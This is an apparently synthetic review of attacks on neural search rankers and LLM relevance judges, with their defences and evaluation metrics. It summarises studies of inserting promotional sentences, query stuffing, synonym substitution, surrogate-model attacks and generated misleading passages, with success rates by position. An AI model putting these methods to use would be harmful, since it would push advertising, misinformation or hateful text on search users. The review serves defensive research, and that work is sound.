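# Defences against content-promotion attacks on neural retrieval and ranking models

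## How neural search scores a document and how added text can mislead it

Neural search systems use language models to rank documents by how well their meaning matches the query, whereas older systems mostly count shared words. They find relevant pages that word matching misses. Web search engines now use them, as do chatbots that retrieve source material. Anyone who controls a web page can try to mislead these systems by adding text to it. The added text may raise the page's rank, or the page may keep its rank while carrying an advertisement or a false claim unrelated to the query. Researchers have developed detectors that lower a suspect page's score, filters that remove it, retrained models, and proofs of limits on what an attacker can do to the top results. Which of these defences might work depends on how the system computes its scores and what the attacker wants.

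### From query to ranked list

The most accurate neural models are too slow to run on every document for every query, so search systems usually work in two stages. First-stage retrieval uses a fast method to pull a shortlist of perhaps 100 or 1,000 documents out of millions. A slower, more accurate reranker then orders the shortlist. In *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020) found that adding their best reranker raised mean reciprocal rank (a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the first relevant result moves up) from 0.184 to 0.383 on a large set of Bing queries. An attacker gains nothing by fooling the reranker if the page never reaches the shortlist. Many attack experiments start from a page that is already on it.

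The classic first-stage method is BM25, a formula with no neural network in it. In the standard form, as the textbook page *Okapi BM25* sets it out, a document's score is a sum over the query's terms:

score = Σ log(N / df) × (k₁ + 1) tf / (k₁ (1 − b + b L / L̄) + tf)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, df the number that contain the term, tf the term's count in this document, L the document's length and L̄ the average length. The constants k₁ and b are tuning parameters; reasonable values are between 1.2 and 2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b. The formula gives rare words more weight. Each repetition of a term adds less than the one before, and the term's total contribution cannot exceed a ceiling. Because L is in the denominator, every extra word in the document lowers the value of existing matches.

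A dense retriever can replace BM25. It encodes the query and each passage as single vectors and scores the passage by how similar its vector is to the query's. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, which makes it practical to search millions of passages. However, it has to compress everything in a passage, on topic or off, into one vector of fixed size.

Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, keep more detail by storing a vector for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each query token the model finds the most similar token in the document, and the score is the sum of these best matches:

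score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

ColBERT still computes document vectors offline, and only the lightweight matching happens at query time. As a reranker, it ran more than 170 times faster than existing rerankers built on BERT, the language model ColBERT also uses. It can also search a whole collection directly.

Cross-encoders give up that advantage. They process the query and the document together as a single input, so that each word of one can affect how the model represents each word of the other, and they must repeat the work for every pair. The cross-encoder that recurs most often in this literature is monoT5, from Nogueira and colleagues. They trained T5, a text-to-text language model, to answer "true" when a document is relevant to a query and "false" when it is not. The score is the probability of "true" when those two words are the only choices:

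P(relevant) = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false))

where each z is the raw number the model assigns to that word. The choice of formula mattered a good deal: when they normalised over the whole vocabulary instead, retrieval quality fell close to zero.

An LLM relevance judge is a general-purpose large language model that developers prompt with written guidelines to grade passages, usually to evaluate a search system. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) used GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 as judges, with grades from 0 to 3. Because any number of passages can share a grade, an attack on a judge succeeds if an off-topic passage gets a 3, even if it doesn't beat competing passages as it would have to in an attack on a ranker.

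### One passage and one added sentence

Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) illustrate the problem in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* with a 19-word passage that defines a SIGMET, a weather advisory about aircraft safety. They add a 13-word sentence to the passage: "The unibody case design and the aesthetics of the Macbook is highly valued."

If the query is the single word "sigmet", which occurs once in the passage both with and without the added sentence, the addition changes only the passage's length. With k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and an average passage length of 58 words, the part of the BM25 formula that depends on the document falls from 1.38 to 1.22. The passage loses about 11% of its score, and any passage that scores between its old and new scores now ranks above it. The position of the added sentence doesn't matter because BM25 ignores word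 order.

Theorists have proposed a set of formal conditions for ranking functions, called the retrieval axioms. One of them holds that a document's score should drop if the document grows longer without better satisfying the query. BM25 meets this condition by construction, but none of the neural scores above contains a length term. ColBERT's formula even favours added text, because extra document tokens add candidates for each maximum and remove none. If the vectors of the original tokens stayed fixed, added text could never lower the score. The score can fall only because BERT computes each token's vector in context, so new neighbours change the old vectors. A dense retriever or a cross-encoder has to learn any penalty for irrelevant text from its training examples, and is not guaranteed to learn one of the right size.

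Parry and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, called attention bleed-through. All these models are transformers, which use attention to let the representation of one token draw on the others. Parry and colleagues suggest that when a relevant sentence comes first, some of its relevance spreads to the text after it. A passage should then score higher with its relevant text before its irrelevant text than in the reverse order. They did find that off-topic text lowers the score less at the end of a passage than at the start, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish that attention is the cause.

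They also had a language model write a sentence about MacBooks that mentions meteorological data and SIGMETs. In their example, adding this sentence did not noticeably change monoT5's score for the passage, but BM25 still scored it lower. Borrowed vocabulary also helps against BM25, because a second occurrence of a query term offsets some of the penalty for added length. But when the tailored text was at the end of the passage, BM25 demoted documents much further on average than the neural models did.

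Scoring long documents in pieces creates another weakness. monoT5 accepts only a limited amount of text, so Nogueira and colleagues split full-length documents into overlapping windows of ten sentences and used the highest window score as the document's score. An advertisement placed after the highest-scoring window does not change that window, so it cannot lower the document's score.

### Lifting a page or loading it

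A ranking attack alters a document to raise its position in the results for a given query. Under the usual definition, which Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) give in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, the altered document must rank above the original, the number of changed terms must stay within a set limit, and the two versions must remain similar enough that a human would not notice the change. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, set the stricter target of a place in the first k results. They also distinguish the payload, the document the attacker wants people to see, from the attack vector, the text added to raise its rank.

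In a promotional insertion, the added text is instead what the attacker wants people to see, and the document is chosen to carry it because it already ranks well. The attacker hopes to lose as little rank as possible. Parry and colleagues study this aim, and they acknowledge that their method cannot raise a document's rank when the attacker does not know the query.

The two attacks need different defences. Making the ranker insensitive to small edits helps against a ranking attack, because the document then falls back to its earlier low position. The same remedy is useless or harmful against a promotional insertion, because the page's other content earned its rank, and a ranker that ignored the advertisement completely would leave the page where the attacker wants it. The defence has to detect the advertisement and lower the page's score for it. A detector of promotional language, however,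 would find little in a page whose author has only replaced a few words with synonyms.

An attacker can deliver a message and raise a passage's rank with the same edit. Tamber and Lin found that adding an unrelated sentence to a passage sometimes leads rankers to place it above the unaltered original.

### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients to find which changes to the text would raise the score fastest. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial search engine. Black-box attackers see only the model's outputs. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides them into score-based attackers, who see each document's relevance score, and decision-based attackers, who see only the order of the results. Most real search engines reveal only this order.

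An attacker who sees only the order of the results can still train a model to imitate the ranker. Wu and colleagues sent many queries to the target system, treated the top results as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and trained a surrogate ranker on those labels. They then used the surrogate's gradients to guide the attack on the real system. The attack is weaker when the surrogate imitates the target poorly, and the number of queries it needs might arouse suspicion. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues query the target only in a preparatory phase, but their procedure still uses a neural ranker afterwards to choose the best sentence and position.

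Parry and colleagues assume the least informed attacker, one who has only the document. Their method uses neither the query nor any output of the ranker, so hiding scores or limiting how many queries users can send would not hinder this attacker.

Studies also differ in how much the attacker controls. Most let the attacker edit one page before the search engine indexes it. Tamber and Lin allow one planted passage and call this the conservative case, since more passages could only improve the attacker's chances. In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants many passages, some optimised to lie close to whole groups of queries in a dense retriever's vector space.

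### The main families of attack

In query and keyword stuffing, the oldest family of attacks, the attacker inserts the query or its important words into an unrelated page. Spam filters have long been able to catch crude versions, but Tamber and Lin included it in their tests because neural models are vulnerable to it too. Sentence insertion puts arbitrary text into a passage that is already relevant, mainly to deliver a message.

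Word substitution makes much smaller changes. PRADA, by Wu and colleagues, identifies the words that most influence the ranking and replaces them with synonyms, keeping each replacement only if the document moves up. RL-MARA, by Liu and colleagues, combines edits to words, phrases and whole sentences. It proposes changes partly from a surrogate model's gradients and chooses the sequence of edits using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards.

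More recent attacks have language models write the text:

- EMPRA, which Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *EMPRA*, shifts the vectors of a document's sentences towards the subject of the query, converts the result back into words and adds it to the document, without needing a surrogate ranker to generate the text.
- CRAFT, the method in *Led to Mislead*, trains a language model on added sentences that had already lifted documents in a neural ranker's results.
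- FSAP, from *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, shows a language model a few harmful documents and has it write a new misleading one, so that the attacker adds pages to the collection instead of editing an existing page.

Fluent text of this kind is harder to filter than a page stuffed with keywords, so a defence that looks for odd wording may work well against one family of attacks but fail against another.

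### The test collections

Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a collection built from queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and the web pages Bing returned. The passage version holds about 8.84 million passages averaging 58 words. Its development set has 6,980 queries, with roughly one passage marked relevant for each. The document version has 3.21 million web pages averaging 1,129 words, which leaves far more room to hide added text. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that the passage labels are binary, so a passage is either marked relevant or not.

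The 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared evaluations) provide finer judgements. Human assessors graded MS MARCO passages from 0 to 3, and researchers commonly count grades 2 and 3 as relevant. The 2019 set has only 43 judged queries, so small differences between defences measured on it deserve caution. Its grades, unlike binary labels, allowed Parry and colleagues to insert text of known relevance into a passage and observe how the ranking changed.

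MS MARCO and the Deep Learning tracks do not label whether a passage is true or harmful. A false medical claim can still be relevant to a medical question, so a ranker that puts it first is not penalised. The FSAP experiments therefore used TREC's Health Misinformation tracks, with 46 topics on COVID-19 from 2020 and 35 on other treatments from 2021. Assessors for these tracks judged whether documents were useful, correct and credible, so researchers can count how often a harmful page outranks a helpful one.

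## How attacks, defences and clean-query effectiveness are measured

Standard search evaluation scores compare a ranked list with human relevance labels. Researchers who study attacks use these scores too, along with measures of how the edited document's rank changes. An attack or a defence can succeed by one measure and fail by another, so it matters which measures a study reports, and on which collections.

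### Scoring a ranked list

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*, chose nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) as their main metric because it uses all four relevance grades and concentrates on the results that users see first. In its common form:

DCG@10 = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / ideal DCG@10

Here gᵢ is the grade of the document at rank i, and the ideal DCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. A grade-3 passage adds 3 points at rank 1, 1.89 at rank 2 and 1.5 at rank 3. Some software replaces g with 2^g − 1, which gives the top grade more weight.

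Mean reciprocal rank needs only a division of documents into relevant and irrelevant:

MRR = (1 / |Q|) Σ 1 / r_q

where |Q| is the number of queries and r_q is the rank of the first relevant result for query q. MRR@10 gives a query zero if the first ten results contain nothing relevant.

Suppose a query has five candidate passages with relevance grades A = 3, B = 2, C = 0, D = 1 and E = 0, where grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. The ranker returns them in alphabetical order. An attacker then adds text to E that moves it to first place. A defence returns E to last place, but it also wrongly flags B as an advertisement and moves it behind C and D.

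| List | Order | DCG@10 | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | A B C D E | 4.69 | 0.985 | 1 |
| After the attack | E A B C D | 3.28 | 0.689 | 0.5 |
| After the attack, with the defence | A C D B E | 4.36 | 0.916 | 1 |

The ideal order, with D ahead of C, has a DCG of 4.76. The defence has completely undone the attack as measured by reciprocal rank, because A is first again and results below the first relevant one do not affect the score. nDCG@10 reflects the damage to B. If E had climbed only to second place, the reciprocal rank would have stayed at 1 while nDCG@10 fell to 0.921.

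Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, report MRR separately for clean and attacked lists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Hardening Everything*, call these two figures CMRR and RMRR (robust MRR). Both studies sample 1,000 MS MARCO queries and rerank BM25's top 100 passages for each. They then pick one passage from each band of ten ranks between 11 and 100, attack all nine, and rank the list again. No attacked passage starts in the top ten, so RMRR can fall below CMRR only if edited passages overtake the first passage labelled relevant. This design suits ranking attacks but doesn't measure the effect of an advertisement in a page that already ranks third.

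### Following the edited document

Mean rank shift is the average number of places that a document loses through the edit:

MRS = (1 / n) Σ [rank(d*) − rank(d)]

where d is the original, d* the edited version and n the number of documents tested. Parry and colleagues replace one document at a time in the retrieved list and rank the list again. A negative value means that the edited document rose; passage E in the example has a shift of −4. The average conceals the spread. A mean loss of 1.8 places could come from ten documents that each lost about two, or from nine that stayed put and one that lost 18.

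The ABNIRML score compares relevance scores instead of ranks. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, designed it to find out which of two texts a ranker prefers. Applied to an original and its edited version, each comparison counts as

- +1 if the original scores higher by more than a threshold δ,
- −1 if the edited version scores higher by more than δ,
- 0 otherwise,

and the ABNIRML score is the average, from −1 to 1. MacAvaney and colleagues set δ separately for each ranker, at the median gap between neighbouring scores in its top ten, so that a difference that counts would probably change the order at least half the time. A result near 0 is ambiguous: the ranker may be indifferent to the edit, or it may have strong preferences that split evenly.

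Parry and colleagues set δ to 0, so even a tiny difference counts in full. If there are no exact ties, a score s then means that the ranker rates the edited version higher in (1 − s)/2 of the comparisons, or 37% of them for a score of 0.26. The score and the mean rank shift can point in opposite directions, because a few large rises in rank can outweigh many small falls. When Parry and colleagues added off-topic text to the end of passages, ColBERT rated the originals higher more often, with a score of 0.09, yet the edited passages rose by a third of a place on average.

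Studies of ranking attacks most often report attack success rate, but they define it differently. Both studies by Liu and colleagues define it as the percentage of attacked documents that end up above their original position, so a rise from 95th to 94th counts as much as a rise from 95th to first. Even an edit that changed scores at random would have a success rate above zero, because it would lift many documents by a place or two. In the 2023 experiments, documents that the attacker had tailored to BERT had a success rate of 56.4% against BM25.

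Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, define success differently for different attacks. Changing words in an irrelevant passage, or inserting the query into it, succeeds only if the passage ranks first. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the passage's score rises at all. Against their undefended reranker, word changes guided by gradients succeeded 97.9% of the time and sentence insertion 21.1%, but these rates do not show which attack is the greater threat because the criteria differ. The number of competing passages also differs between models, since a passage must outrank 8.8 million others to rank first in their dense retriever but only about a hundred in their reranker. Tamber and Lin had earlier reported how often attacked passages ranked first and how often they reached the top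 five. For LLM judges, they reported the share of attacked passages given a perfect grade and the share graded at least 2.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's budget. Tamber and colleagues allow up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidate texts in each, and warn that smaller budgets make a model look more robust than it is. With a budget this large, however, the success rate can fail to show a defence's effect. Against their dense retriever, the gradient-guided attack succeeded every time before and after the most comprehensive defensive training, but the average number of edits it needed rose from 16 to 24. They count a failed attack as 512 edits, so when many attacks fail, this average understates the number of edits an attacker would need.

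Location square deviation measures how far an attack disturbs the whole list. Liu and colleagues describe it as the average deviation between documents' positions in the original and attacked lists, expressed as a percentage. They cite Sun, Li and Zhao (2022), *Reorder and then Parse, Fast and Accurate Discontinuous Constituency Parsing*, a paper on word order in sentences, as its source. In the five-passage example, E moves four places and each of the others moves one, so the average is 1.6 places, or 4 if the moves are squared as the name suggests. The description doesn't specify whether to square the moves or what 100% would mean, so it is safest to compare figures only within a single study. The measure also gives a disturbance near rank 90 the same weight as one at the top.

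All the measures that track the edited document need to be reported alongside a measure of ranking quality, because a ranker can score perfectly on them and still be useless for search. A ranker that ignored the text and returned a fixed order, for example, would have an attack success rate of zero and no deviation.

### Promotion that keeps its rank

Suppose the attacker puts an advertisement into passage A, and A stays first. The attack success rate and the rank shift are both zero. If A keeps its old label, nDCG@10 and the reciprocal rank are also unchanged. By every measure so far, the attack would count as a failure, even though the advertiser now has an advertisement in the top-ranked passage.

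Parry and colleagues therefore compute a reciprocal rank for the promotion itself, which they call mean reciprocal promotional reduction (MRPR):

MRPR = (1 / |Q|) Σ 1 / p_q

where p_q is the rank of the first result that carries promotion. They obtain it by attaching the relevance labels only to the edited documents. Lower is better. In the example the value is 1 before any defence, and it falls to 1/3 if a detector moves A down to third place. Like MRR, it depends on one document per query, so a second advertisement immediately below the first adds nothing to it.

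Whether moving A down improves the results depends on how good A still is. The TREC assessors gave grade 3 to passages dedicated to the query that contain the exact answer. Grade 2 allows an answer that is "hidden amongst extraneous information", which is a fair description of a good passage with an advertisement in it. The assessors never saw the edited version, and the researcher has to choose a label for it:

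| Grade of A with the advertisement | nDCG@10 with A first | nDCG@10 with A moved to third |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original label kept) | 0.985 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.912 |
| 0 | 0.643 | 0.924 |

The same defence counts as harmful under the first two labels and beneficial under the last. Relevance grades alone are not enough to decide how much an engine should penalise a useful page for carrying an advertisement, which is a policy decision and needs a separate label.

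Parry and colleagues avoid regrading by keeping 100 original passages and 100 edited copies for each query. The copies evidently count as irrelevant, since nDCG@10 rises when the defence pushes them down. This makes the detector's effect easy to see, but it also overstates the defence's benefit, because the original passage is still there to take a demoted copy's place. On the real web, an advertiser who edits a page usually replaces the old version, so when the engine demotes the page, the user may lose the answer along with the advertisement.

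### The four runs of a complete evaluation

A complete evaluation ranks the clean collection and the attacked collection, each with and without the defence. In the earlier example, where the attacker lifts E, the detector misjudges B whether or not anyone has touched E. The four values of nDCG@10 are therefore:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean list | 0.985 | 0.916 |
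| Attacked list | 0.689 | 0.916 |

The attack lowers the score by 0.296, and the defence recovers 0.227 of that. On the clean list, the defence lowers the score by 0.069. The attacked row alone would show a large improvement and no loss. Adding the undefended clean run would show that the attacked list, once defended, still scores 0.069 below the original, but not why. The shortfall might be leftover damage from the attack, which a stronger defence could reduce, or damage from the defence itself, which a stronger version would probably increase. Only the defended clean run can distinguish the two. Here it shows the same 0.069 loss without any attack, so the whole shortfall comes from the defence.

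Users bear the cost on clean lists in every ordinary search, whereas the recovery helps only when someone has attacked the results. If a share p of queries face attacked lists, the defence raises average quality only when

p > clean cost / (clean cost + recovery)

which in the example is about 23%. An engine might still accept a defence below that threshold if it keeps harmful false claims out of first place.

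Published evaluations often lack part of this design. Parry and colleagues' main results cover the attacked collection with and without their detector, but they do not include a run of the detector on an unattacked collection. They expect false positives to do little harm because the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is high, but they measured precision on a test set in which half the passages carried promotion. For text written by GPT-3.5, a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.49 (the share of promotional passages it caught) imply that the detector flagged about 8% of clean passages. If one passage in a hundred carried promotion, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. These figures cannot be converted into a loss of nDCG@10 because the defence uses the detector's confidence rather than a yes-or-no flag. Measuring that loss would require running the defence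 on an unattacked collection.

Tamber and colleagues report nDCG@10 on clean collections with and without defensive training. For attacks, they report only success rates and numbers of edits, which do not measure how much worse the user's results become.

Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a BERT ranker with and without a defence, both before and after an attack. Without a defence, the attack lowered MRR@10 from 0.383 to 0.323. With CertDR, a defence built on a mathematical guarantee, the score fell only from 0.320 to 0.303. The drop was less than a third as large, but the defended ranker scored lower than the undefended one even on the attacked lists. The reported attack success rate was also much lower with CertDR, 57% against 92%, though the study used a different, conditional definition to compute CertDR's figure.

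The four runs also have to use the same defence, with the same settings. Parry and colleagues chose the mixing weight that gave the best nDCG@10 for each position of the inserted text, and for monoT5 it ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. An operator doesn't know where the next advertisement will be, so has to pick one weight and accept the loss of effectiveness on clean queries that comes with it. But the attacked runs need repeating for each kind of attack. *Stop Hardening Everything* tests one attack that the defence was built on and one that it was not. The results also depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. The word-change attacks of Tamber and colleagues use the scores of the model under test to search for edits, which is a harder test than reusing documents written to fool the undefended ranker.

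### Thin labels and few queries

Missing labels affect all the ranking scores. In the MS MARCO development set, 94% of queries have a single labelled passage, and *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and Yan, 2021) reports that the passage a modern ranker puts first often appears better than the labelled one. A defence that reorders equally good passages near the top may therefore raise or lower MRR without making a difference that users would notice. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces random noise but does not remove systematic errors in the labels.

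The TREC 2019 passage labels are much denser, with about 215 judgements per query according to MacAvaney and colleagues. Denser labels can raise MRR substantially. Craswell and colleagues report that the best run in the same track's document task had a reciprocal rank of 0.487 with labels derived from MS MARCO and 0.961 with the TREC assessors' labels. When a query has many relevant results, one of them nearly always ranks first, and if an attack displaces it, another may be just behind. MRR on this set is therefore close to its ceiling and may change little even when an attack does considerable damage, so nDCG@10 is the better guide.

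Because the labels were dense, the budget covered only 43 of the 200 queries for which participants ranked results. If the first relevant passage for one query slips from first place to second, MRR over 43 queries falls by 0.012. For nDCG@10, suppose the effect of a defence varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is then about ±0.046 with 43 queries, against ±0.009 with 1,000. With 43 queries, a real loss of 0.02 or 0.03 in nDCG@10 on clean queries could easily go undetected.

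In one of Parry and colleagues' monoT5 tests, for example, MRR was 0.062 lower with the defence than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 43 queries, that is weak evidence that the loss is not real. They averaged over five advertised subjects, which reduces the influence of any particular advertisement, but each average uses the same 43 queries.

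## Experiments that insert text into documents and watch the ranking

To find out what a defence has to correct, researchers add text to a document, change nothing else and rank the list again. Parry and colleagues first did this with text whose relevance they already knew. For each of the 43 judged queries in the TREC 2019 set, they took BM25's top 100 passages and added text from one of three sources: passages graded 2 or 3 for the query, passages graded 0 or 1, and passages judged for other queries, which they treated as off topic. They placed the text before, in the middle of or after each passage. In further runs, they placed it directly before or after the passage's most relevant sentence, which they identified with a separate sentence-embedding model. They tested BM25, ColBERT, monoT5 and the dense retriever Contriever.

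### Off-topic text and promotional sentences

Off-topic text cost a passage this many places on average (a negative number is a rise):

| Where the text went | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 18.1 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| In the middle | 18.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| After the passage | 18.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Just before the most relevant sentence | 18.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
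| Just after the most relevant sentence | 18.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

BM25 lowered the edited passages by an average of 18 places, which is a heavy penalty given that the average loss would be 49.5 if every passage fell to the bottom of its list of 100. The neural models always imposed a smaller penalty, and its size depended on where in the passage the text was inserted. In monoT5, the same kind of text lowered a passage by about nine places when inserted at the start and about two when inserted at the end. In ColBERT, text inserted at the end brought almost no penalty.

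Parry and colleagues then turned to advertising. They chose five subjects (Finlandia vodka, Honda motorcycles, MacBooks, Russia and the Czech Republic) and took one sentence about each from Wikipedia edits that editors had rejected as promotional. These fixed sentences were the same in every passage. For comparison, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 wrote a new sentence for each passage, using the passage and the subject but not the query. The average losses were:

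| Sentence and position | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, before the passage | 17.0 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 2, before | 12.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3.5, before | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Fixed, after the passage | 17.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2, after | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, after | 10.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The position of the inserted sentence mattered more than its wording. In monoT5, moving the fixed sentence from the start of the document to the end reduced the drop in rank by about eight places, while tailoring it but leaving it at the start reduced the drop by about four. Doing both reduced it by about eleven. In ColBERT, tailoring made no real difference at the start and helped only when the sentence came later. BM25 also demoted documents with tailored sentences less than those with fixed ones, but still by at least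 ten places.

An advertiser who cannot see the query can therefore keep nearly all of a page's rank under monoT5. It is less certain that readers would accept the inserted sentences, because Parry and colleagues only inspected them informally. Some fitted well, such as one that recommended Honda motorcycles for exploring the Isle of Man. Others were absurd, such as a claim that vodka helps to make the perfect plastic bag for sous vide cooking. Another fitted its page smoothly but could do harm, because it suggested vodka as a way to relax after a day of managing high blood pressure. Tamber and Lin add that tailoring can dilute the advertiser's message, since much of the sentence serves to connect it to the page.

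### Attention bleed-through

Parry and colleagues explain the position effect by attention bleed-through, the idea that relevance spreads from a relevant sentence to the text after it. If t₁ is a text more relevant to the query q than t₀, they predict that

score(q, t₁ then t₀) > score(q, t₀ then t₁)

However, attention in BERT and in T5's encoder runs in both directions. Attention alone therefore doesn't explain why relevance would spread forwards but not backwards, and Parry and colleagues have to attribute the direction to the models' information about word order.

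The runs that insert text around the most relevant sentence come closest to testing the hypothesis directly. Passages ranked by monoT5 fell 6.9 places when off-topic text was inserted just before that sentence and 3.0 places when it was inserted just after, as the hypothesis predicts. The rank changes also varied less from passage to passage when the text was close to the relevant sentence. But text before the relevant sentence is also nearer the start of the passage, and it pushes the relevant sentence back. A model that gave more weight to whatever came first would produce the same difference. Passages also fell less when the text was at the very end than when it was right after the relevant sentence (1.9 places against 3.0), which suggests that distance from the start matters as well.

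The runs with relevant text are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In monoT5, adding this text raised passages by an average of 18.1 places when it was put at the start of the passage and 15.9 when it was put at the end, so it was probably more relevant than most of the passages that received it. If so, the formula predicts a higher score with the text at the start. The average rises fit this prediction, but monoT5 scored the edited passage above the original more often with the text at the end (about 83% of comparisons) than at the start (about 72%).

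Position bias may also come from training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) observed that relevant text in MS MARCO's training examples is concentrated near the start of documents. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write queries that only one third could answer. They kept a query only if three rerankers agreed on which third answered it. They then trained eight pretrained models as dense retrievers, each on four versions of the data: answers always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or evenly spread.

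All eight models, including one with no explicit encoding of position, retrieved best when the answer was in the position that training had emphasised. ModernBERT-base scored 43% lower on its worst answer position than on its best when the answers in its training data were always at the beginning, and 9% lower when they were evenly spread. A preference for early text is therefore at least partly learned, and training can reverse it.

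These results do not refute bleed-through, because a model could apply a learned preference through attention. They also come from dense retrievers, in experiments that varied the position of the answer, not of an advertisement. Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cross-encoders are fairly robust to the position of the answer, yet monoT5, a cross-encoder, was clearly sensitive to the position of off-topic text. A stronger test would be to block attention between the advertisement and the rest of the passage and check whether the position effect disappears. The result would matter for defences, because if relevance does bleed between sentences, a detector that reads a few sentences at a time, like the one Parry and colleagues built, avoids much of the problem. A bias from the training data instead calls for different training data.

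### Queries, keywords and random sentences

Tamber and Lin studied a more ambitious attacker, who wants to rank at the very top of the results. They tested five embedding models (dense retrievers), four rerankers and two judges on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. In sentence injection, they added a random MS MARCO sentence to the passage the model already scored highest for the query. In query and keyword injection, they added the query or its main words to a random passage or to a meaningless string of words.

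The results for one random sentence show how much position matters. Each cell gives the percentage of edited passages that ranked first, then the percentage that ranked in the top five. For the two judges, each cell gives the percentage graded 3, then the percentage graded 2 or higher.

| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (embedding) | 2.5 / 34.2 | 4.3 / 48.9 | 6.8 / 59.6 |
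| BGE-large (embedding) | 8.7 / 56.3 | 9.1 / 68.9 | 10.7 / 76.3 |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 0.4 / 57.3 | 4.7 / 84.7 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 0.0 / 42.1 | 2.3 / 77.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 53.2 / 97.9 | 31.7 / 94.6 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge) | 22.6 / 59.5 | 25.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 59.8 |

As in the earlier study, off-topic text lowered a passage's ranking least when it came at the end, for most retrievers and rerankers. GPT-4o, however, gave the top grade most often when the random sentence came first, and adding a second random sentence there raised that share slightly, from 53.2% to 55.7%. With monoT5-base, a second sentence at the start cut top-five placings from 57% to 35%. The judges' second figures overstate the problem, since grade 2 can be the right grade for such a passage, though a grade of 3 is harder to justify.

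Inserting the query worked best at the start of a passage. monoT5-base ranked a random passage first 7.6% of the time with one copy of the query at the start, and never with a copy at the end. Three copies at the start raised the figure to 29.3%. In BGE-base, where the passage had to outrank the whole collection, the extra copies raised success from 0.4% to 17.5%, and to 43.5% when the rest of the passage was random words. The two judges almost never gave these passages a good grade, except that Llama-3.1 gave at least grade 2 to 22% of the random-word passages that ended with the query's keywords.

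Attackers can generate a relevant passage instead of finding a page that already ranks well. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words and put a random sentence at the start of each. monoT5-base ranked 30% to 36% of these first, compared with 0.4% of edited passages from the collection. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave 93% to 100% of the generated passages the top grade. The ranker results are not fully comparable, because an edited passage must rank above its own original to come first, whereas a newly written passage has no original in the collection.

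Larger models were not reliably safer. Inserting random sentences was more effective against BGE-large than BGE-base, and more effective against GPT-4o than the much smaller Llama-3.1. monoT5-large was less vulnerable than monoT5-base to random sentences, but more vulnerable to a query added to random words. Most of the models also did not penalise hateful text. With sentence lengths matched, BGE-large ranked passages first 18.6% of the time when they began with hateful sentences and 13.8% of the time when they began with ordinary ones. Only the judges marked down passages with hateful sentences, and GPT-4o still gave 41% of them the top grade. A defence therefore has to add a penalty for hateful text separately. Tamber and Lin tried classifiers and stricter judge prompts for this purpose, with uneven results.

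### Why the two studies differ

Parry and colleagues found that promotional text nearly always lowers a page's rank, while Tamber and Lin emphasise how often such text reaches the top results. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Suppose an edited passage scores slightly below its original but above every other passage. Tamber and Lin leave the original in the collection, so the edited copy comes second, which counts as a success only by the looser of their two measures. Parry and colleagues replace the original, so the edited passage stays first.

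The starting positions differ too. Tamber and Lin edit the highest-scoring passage for each query, which may score well above the next one and can drop four places without leaving the top five. Parry and colleagues average over the whole list of 100. Many passages in the middle of such a list probably have similar scores, so a passage whose score falls slightly can drop several places.

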